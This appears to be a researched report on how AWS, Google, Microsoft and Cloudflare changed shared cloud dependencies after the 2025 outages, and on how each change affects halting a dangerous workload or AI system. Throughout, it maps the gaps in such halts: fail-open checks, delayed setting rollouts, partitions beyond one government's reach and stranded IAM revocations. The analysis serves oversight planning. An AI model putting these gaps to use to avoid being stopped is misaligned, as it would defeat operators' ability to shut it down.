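On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Lawfare, the Commission saw legal risks in relying on US providers because US authorities could demand data and US sanctions could interrupt service. The bill would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty, and a provider under foreign control could not reach the top two. "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, in Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US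 tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026).

The proposal concerns what public bodies buy for sensitive data and does not ban US companies (Silicon Canals, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on it (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

Nine days after the Commission published the bill, Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of the European Parliament, warned that foreign governments could "simply switch off" the technology behind Europe's hospitals and energy grids, according to PYMNTS, which cited the news site Euractiv. Saliba's group wants critical private companies to assess their dependence too. France's digital minister said the episode had strengthened her resolve, while Germany's would not commit himself. *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will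 increase dependency on US tech* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports that CISPE, the association of independent European providers, warned that most of them could not meet the bill's conditions and that the bill would deepen dependence on US technology.

The European worry has a real legal basis, and the June order showed how quickly the US government can use such powers. There is less evidence for the most extreme fear, that it would order a cloud provider to shut down the servers of a European government or company. It did not do so in any of these cases, and the large industrial company that lost its Microsoft services lost them after the EU imposed sanctions.

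Moving sensitive work to European-owned clouds would put it beyond the reach of a US order to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but would not protect it from accidents such as a field left blank in a provider's internal tool. The move would also make a worldwide halt harder to order. At present, the US government could in principle reach most of Europe's rented servers through those three companies. If Europe succeeds in moving, stopping an AI system with copies on both sides of the Atlantic would take orders from at least two governments, which would have to agree that the system was dangerous while it was still running.

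## Which dependencies providers have removed or kept

After their outages in 2025, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all released or promised changes to limit the damage from a failure in a shared service. AWS also opened a separate European cloud for customers who worry about orders from the US government. These changes were meant to prevent outages and keep customers, but they also affect both ways of halting a workload. Withdrawal works less well if a service fails open or keeps a local copy of what it needs. An instruction takes longer to arrive if the provider rolls out new settings gradually, and it doesn't cross from one partition to another. A few changes make instructions more reliable by giving operators a second way to send them.

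Some of the changes are still only promises, and customers have to switch on several of the others themselves.

### A standby for AWS's DNS controls

Five weeks after the Virginia outage of October 2025, AWS released "accelerated recovery" for Route 53, its DNS service. According to AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*, Route 53 keeps a copy in Oregon of a customer's public DNS zone, the set of public records for a domain name. If Virginia is out of action for an extended period, AWS redirects change requests for those records to Oregon. It aims to do this within about 60 minutes of detecting the problem. In December 2021, customers had to wait seven hours before they could change their records.

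Route 53's accelerated recovery is free but off by default, and a customer can't turn it on once AWS has switched to Oregon. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 launches Accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* describes setup as taking a couple of minutes, but AWS's documentation advises customers to allow up to several hours. The feature is unavailable in GovCloud and China, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (2025).

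AWS also leaves out private zones, which hold the names that a customer's servers use to find one another inside a private network. If a company's programs in Ireland find their database by a private name, the company still can't point that name at a backup database while Route 53's control plane is down.

Only 13 types of request work after the switch to Oregon: 12 look up information and one edits records. Customers can't create or delete zones, or change the settings of health checks. AWS describes making changes through programs and command-line tools, so an operator who has only used the web console may have to learn these tools during an emergency.

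Route 53 accepts changes in only one region at a time. Virginia receives every change and copies it to Oregon until AWS switches over. A change accepted just before Virginia fails may never reach Oregon. AWS calls these "stranded changes", and customers have to find them and send them again. Customers can use a change's identifier to check its status. For a stranded change, the status may be "pending" during the failure, and after the switch Route 53 reports that no such change exists.

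Route 53 could therefore accept an operator's order to redirect a dangerous program's public name and then lose the order. The feature still makes a halt by instruction somewhat more dependable, because the operator can send the order again through Oregon. However, the order would only keep new visitors away, and the server would continue to run. The feature makes almost no difference to withdrawal, because Route 53 already answered lookups without its control plane.

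It also wouldn't have prevented the October 2025 outage. AWS reported no fault in Route 53 that night, and the empty record came from AWS's own software.

### What AWS has changed in its identity services

AWS now handles requests to the global STS endpoint locally. This is its most useful change for running programs, and it requires no action from most customers. Outside the opt-in regions, it removes the main way that losing the Virginia region could eventually have cut off a running program.

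In September 2026, AWS still documented a single control plane for IAM, in Northern Virginia, so permission changes in every commercial region depend on it.

Since February 2026, AWS has let companies copy IAM Identity Center, which handles employees' logins, from its primary region to others. If the primary region fails, employees can sign in through another region with the permissions they already have. According to AWS (2026), the feature works in the 17 commercial regions that are enabled by default. It requires an encryption key that works in several regions and an outside login provider such as Okta. AWS suggests arranging emergency access for privileged users in case that provider fails.

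Administrators can still change permissions only in the primary region. In other regions, they can mostly just view the settings, but AWS lets them revoke a user's session. If Virginia failed, a security team could therefore use a region that still worked to sign out a suspicious employee. This wouldn't stop a program on a server, since servers get their credentials from another service.

When the primary region is healthy, the copies also spread instructions, usually within a few seconds, according to AWS's *Replicate IAM Identity Center to an additional Region*.

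During the sign-in trouble of November 15, 2026, companies that had set up copies could presumably have signed in through another region, while the rest would have needed another login prepared in advance.

In June, AWS also added replication across regions to Cognito, which developers use to handle logins for their applications. InfoQ (2026) reports that each region accepts access tokens issued by the other, so users stay signed in when an application moves between regions. Previously, teams had to build their own copying systems, and users often had to reset their passwords after a move. An application that uses the new feature would be harder to halt by withdrawing its login service in one region.

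In 2026 AWS also added "dependency discovery" to Resilience Hub, a tool that helps customers prepare for outages. If the feature works well, fewer dependencies will stay hidden, and more customers will remove the ones that could be used to halt their workloads.

AWS does not appear to have announced a second IAM control plane at re:Invent, its annual conference, in early December 2026. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, describes the main launches, which were mostly AI products and partner programs. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, AWS also previewed dollar limits on customers' spending on AI models and separate identities for individual AI agents. With separate identities, an operator could block one agent without blocking the company's other agents. If AWS manages these identities through IAM's existing control plane, the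 block would still have to go through Virginia.

### A European cloud that can run alone

AWS has gone furthest in removing shared services with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. The cloud is a separate partition with its own IAM, billing system and Route 53.

In its *Design approach*, written before the launch, AWS also promised separate networks, a European security center and a new root certificate authority to certify the identity of servers. The cloud's DNS servers use only names under European top-level domains, so its own DNS doesn't rely on a name that an American registry could disable. A customer with a .com or .org address would still face that risk.

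AWS says the cloud has no critical dependencies outside the EU and is designed to "continue operations indefinitely" if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. At the launch, AWS said it could also keep going if the United States imposed restrictions, the journalist Turner reported. These statements describe a design that would need a long disconnection to test properly.

AWS's documentation can mislead readers on this point. The sovereign cloud's website has a copy of the general IAM page, including a passage about a single control plane in Virginia that applies only to the commercial partition. A banner above the page warns that details may differ, and AWS refers readers to a separate guide for the differences.

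The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says AWS partitions share nothing except the ability to communicate over the internet. Revoking a customer's permissions in the commercial partition would therefore not affect a copy of its workload in the sovereign cloud in Brandenburg, and withdrawing a service in Virginia shouldn't either. To halt that copy, someone would have to give a second order inside the sovereign cloud, whose staff are EU residents subject to EU law.

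Two links with the rest of Amazon remain: AWS's global teams write the software, and the European staff may consult them about difficult problems. If those teams stopped sending updates, the servers would presumably keep running, but security holes would accumulate. Withholding updates would therefore be too slow to use in an emergency. A defect in the shared software could also reach both partitions, much as one in Google's quota code reached all of Google's regions in 2025.

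The cloud is also linked to Amazon by ownership, through a German parent company. InfoQ reports doubts about whether this structure can protect data from American legal demands. AWS's plans for handling legal demands also focus on requests for data, and don't explain what staff would do if the US government ordered Amazon to cut off a customer. An advisory board gives opinions on whether the cloud can operate independently. AWS first planned four members, one of them independent, but the board now has five, and AWS says two are unaffiliated with Amazon. The board must act in the sovereign cloud's interest, but its role is advisory, so it may not be able to block an order.

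### Clouds run by partners, or in a customer's own building

Microsoft and Google have responded differently to the fear of a "kill switch", using partnerships and joint ventures with local companies, according to the research company Forrester. In France, for example, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud services, and Thales owns S3NS, which offers Google's. A government that wanted to halt a workload there might have to deal with the French company as well as the American one. But the local company still needs the American company's software, much as AWS's European staff do.

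Both providers also sell systems for customers who want no connection to the provider. Google Distributed Cloud has an "air-gapped" version, and Microsoft's Azure Local has a disconnected mode. The customer runs cloud software on machines in its own building, with local systems for identity and administration. Google and Microsoft cannot withdraw a shared service from a disconnected system or send it an instruction, so somebody on the premises would have to stop the workload.

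Providers are also starting to offer AI models in customers' own buildings. On December 2, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers can run Claude in their own data centers, on AWS-supplied equipment called AI Factories. In June, Anthropic and AWS had cut off two Claude models for everyone within a day. It is unclear whether they could also cut off a model running in a customer's data center, or how much these installations depend on an AWS region.

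### Google's undated promises

In June 2025, Google promised changes that bear directly on halting a workload. Its incident report, which Ventrata copied, says Google will split Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open. Google also promised to audit every system that uses globally copied data and to spread new data in steps, with enough time between them to catch mistakes. It will do this even when the business would like a change to take effect everywhere at once, as with quotas.

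Failing open would make withdrawal useless against Service Control, because a crash like the one in June 2025 should then leave customers' programs working.

Failing open could also weaken an instruction to block a customer. If Google flagged a dangerous customer's project for abuse and the system that checks for such flags then broke down, a check that fails open would let the customer back in. Google would have to make this check fail closed, or also stop the customer's servers another way.

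Copying data gradually would delay any instruction sent as a quota or policy. Such an instruction could previously have reached every region within seconds. Google hasn't said how slow the new process is or whether it would make an exception for emergencies.

Google gave no deadlines and does not appear to have reported finishing the work. BTW Media argues that Google is responsible for proving that it has completed the repairs. BTW Media also lists several earlier failures that fixing Service Control would not have prevented, including one in February 2021, when a bug stopped Google from updating its networks globally.

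The London power failure of October 2026 showed that some of Google's services also had unexpected dependencies between the region's three availability zones, only one of which had lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that control planes serving the whole region kept sending requests to components in the zone without power and waiting for replies. Customers who moved their work to the other two zones also used up the spare capacity there, so some automatic recoveries failed. In AlloyDB, one of Google's database services, some recoveries started up to 95 minutes late.

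According to the same report, Dataflow, a data-processing service, stopped responding to requests to cancel jobs in the zone that had lost power. Customers could cancel the jobs only after the power returned and the jobs recovered. The power loss hadn't fully halted the jobs, since they restarted by themselves.

This time Google published dates for many of its repairs. Nearly all the dated repairs concern the power equipment. Google's general promises to test cloud services more widely and warn customers sooner have no dates.

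### Microsoft's repairs to Front Door

Microsoft has published more about its progress than Google. Most of its changes to Front Door, its web traffic service, apply to every customer automatically.

Before the outages of October 2025, Front Door sent a customer's new settings to all its sites within 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft slowed delivery to about 45 minutes by adding stages and longer waits between them (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025). By March 2026 it took about 20 minutes, and Microsoft aimed to reach 15 by the end of April (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, *Azure Front Door*, 2026).

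Microsoft could speed up again partly because each server now runs a separate process called the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic and loads all new settings first. If they crash it, the rest of the server never receives them. If bad settings get past the Food Taster and crash the process that manages the server, the processes that handle traffic now continue with the last settings that worked. In October 2025, such a crash took down the whole server.

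The company tested this in January 2026 by sending faulty settings. The Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected.

If Microsoft used Front Door's settings to block a dangerous service, the order would now take perhaps 15 to 20 minutes to arrive everywhere, instead of 5 to 10. This delay is modest compared with the 30 minutes that OpenAI's responders get to identify a false alarm. The order would also have to pass every stage, because Microsoft no longer lets its engineers bypass the protection system, as they did on October 9. Withdrawal has become less effective because a server that can't get new settings keeps using its old ones.

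Microsoft moved its own critical services that failed on October 29 to a separate group of Front Door servers, which run on day-old settings. The delay should give engineers time to notice a bad setting before it reaches these servers. The same delay would apply to an instruction to halt a workload if it were sent through the settings.

In February 2026, Microsoft simulated the complete loss of Front Door, in effect testing whether withdrawing it would halt Microsoft's critical services. The company reported that these services switched to another route and traffic continued normally.

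Other customers have to arrange their own alternatives. Microsoft tells those with critical applications to assume that global routing can fail and prepare a second path. It compares the division of work to a city, where the authorities maintain the roads and owners are responsible for their buildings.

Some repairs would make a halt easier to undo. Recovery was slow in October 2025 because a defect made Microsoft's servers discard their stored customer settings and reprocess all of them. The servers now keep the stored copies and discard only those that turn out to be faulty, which cut recovery from about 4.5 hours to about one hour. Microsoft wants to reduce this to under ten minutes by having each server load only the settings of customers who are usually active at its site, and load the rest on request. It postponed completion of this change from March to April 2026.

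The largest change was due in June 2026, when Microsoft planned to divide Front Door into small cells so that one customer's settings or traffic could no longer harm all the others. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed that the cells are in use, and a promised article about them doesn't seem to have come out. If the cells exist, switching one off would affect fewer other customers, but it would also be less likely to stop a workload that runs worldwide.

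These repairs are specific to Front Door. They did not prevent the failures of Azure's network gateways in September 2026 or of Exchange Online in November, which had other causes. Microsoft's repair list doesn't include Entra ID, although Entra's backup authentication system already makes it harder to withdraw sign-ins.

### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" program

Cloudflare had two global outages, on November 18 and December 5, 2025, and started a repair program called "Code Orange: Fail Small". On May 1, 2026, it reported that the work was complete.

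In most cases, Cloudflare no longer sends new settings to its whole network instantly. A system named Snapstone releases them gradually and reverses the change if it detects a problem. A server that can't read new settings keeps using the old ones, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". If it has no old settings, it fails open or closed, whichever Cloudflare's engineers judged safer for that service.

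Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. For Workers, which runs customers' programs, updates go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. If an instruction to stop a program were rolled out the same way, it would reach a large AI company later than a hobbyist.

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a failure of its network could lock out the engineers who had to repair it. As another part of the program, it has built backup authorization routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practiced using them on April 7. Operators could use the same routes to stop a workload during an outage.

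Cloudflare says the program would have prevented both 2025 outages. It doesn't make that claim about the February 2026 incident, in which an automated task withdrew customers' internet addresses while the program was still under way.

### The state of each change

Microsoft and Cloudflare applied most of their changes to all customers, while AWS made many of its changes optional. The table gives the status of each change in early December 2026, based on what the companies have made public.

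| Change | Status | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: standby in Oregon for changes to public DNS | Released; customers must switch it on | Instructions can survive the loss of Virginia, after about an hour |
| AWS: standby for changes to private DNS | Absent | Instructions still depend on Virginia |
| AWS: local answers from the global STS endpoint | On in default regions; absent in opt-in regions | Weakens withdrawal |
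| AWS: copies of Identity Center | Released; customers must set them up | Operators can still sign in to give orders |
| AWS: second IAM control plane | Absent | Changes to permissions still depend on Virginia |
| AWS: European Sovereign Cloud | Open; customers must move there | Beyond the reach of withdrawals and instructions in the commercial partition |
| Google: Service Control fails open | Promised; completion not reported | Weakens withdrawal; could also let a blocked customer back in during a failure |
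| Google: gradual copying of global data | Promised; completion not reported | Delays instructions |
| Microsoft: slower Front Door settings | On for everyone | Delays instructions by about 10 minutes |
| Microsoft: servers continue on their last good settings | On for everyone | Weakens withdrawal |
| Microsoft: separate Front Door servers for its own services | First group of services moved by December 2025 | Weakens withdrawal; delays instructions by a day |
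| Microsoft: small Front Door cells | Due June 2026; not confirmed | Limits how far a withdrawal reaches |
| Cloudflare: gradual settings, with old ones as a fallback | On in most cases | Weakens withdrawal; delays instructions |

### Critics of AWS, and its reasons for central control

Most of the criticism concerns Northern Virginia. heise online's *AWS introduces DNS emergency system after US-East outages* argues that a lot can go wrong during the 60 minutes before the DNS standby takes over, and questions whether this is fast enough for banks and their regulators. It also notes that in 2022 the research company Gartner called the region a weak point in AWS's cloud and warned that it made crises harder to manage.

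AWS responded to such complaints in 2024 by saying that Virginia was as reliable as its other regions but carried a much heavier load because of its size. But Schmidt (2026), in *A Year of AWS Outages*, calls Virginia the least reliable major AWS region in 2025, almost three times worse than the next, based on figures that the monitoring company StatusGator collected from status pages. Both could be partly right. A region with more services and customers has more that can break, and a small fault there is more likely to appear on a status page. Either way, customers who depend on Virginia's control planes are exposed to its outages.

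Schmidt also thinks that running a workload in several regions is still very hard, even with AI tools. Many customers may therefore never set up the optional protections that AWS has released.

AWS presents central control of Identity Center as an advantage, since a company can manage all its employees' access from one place.

The need to avoid conflicting changes probably explains why AWS doesn't run two active control planes for IAM, but not why IAM has no standby, since the DNS feature has a standby and still lets only one region accept changes at a time. The likely obstacle is stranded changes, which are more dangerous in an identity system. A lost DNS change sends some visitors to the wrong server for a while, but if the lost change was meant to revoke a dangerous program's permissions, every region would keep accepting that program's requests until somebody noticed and resent it.
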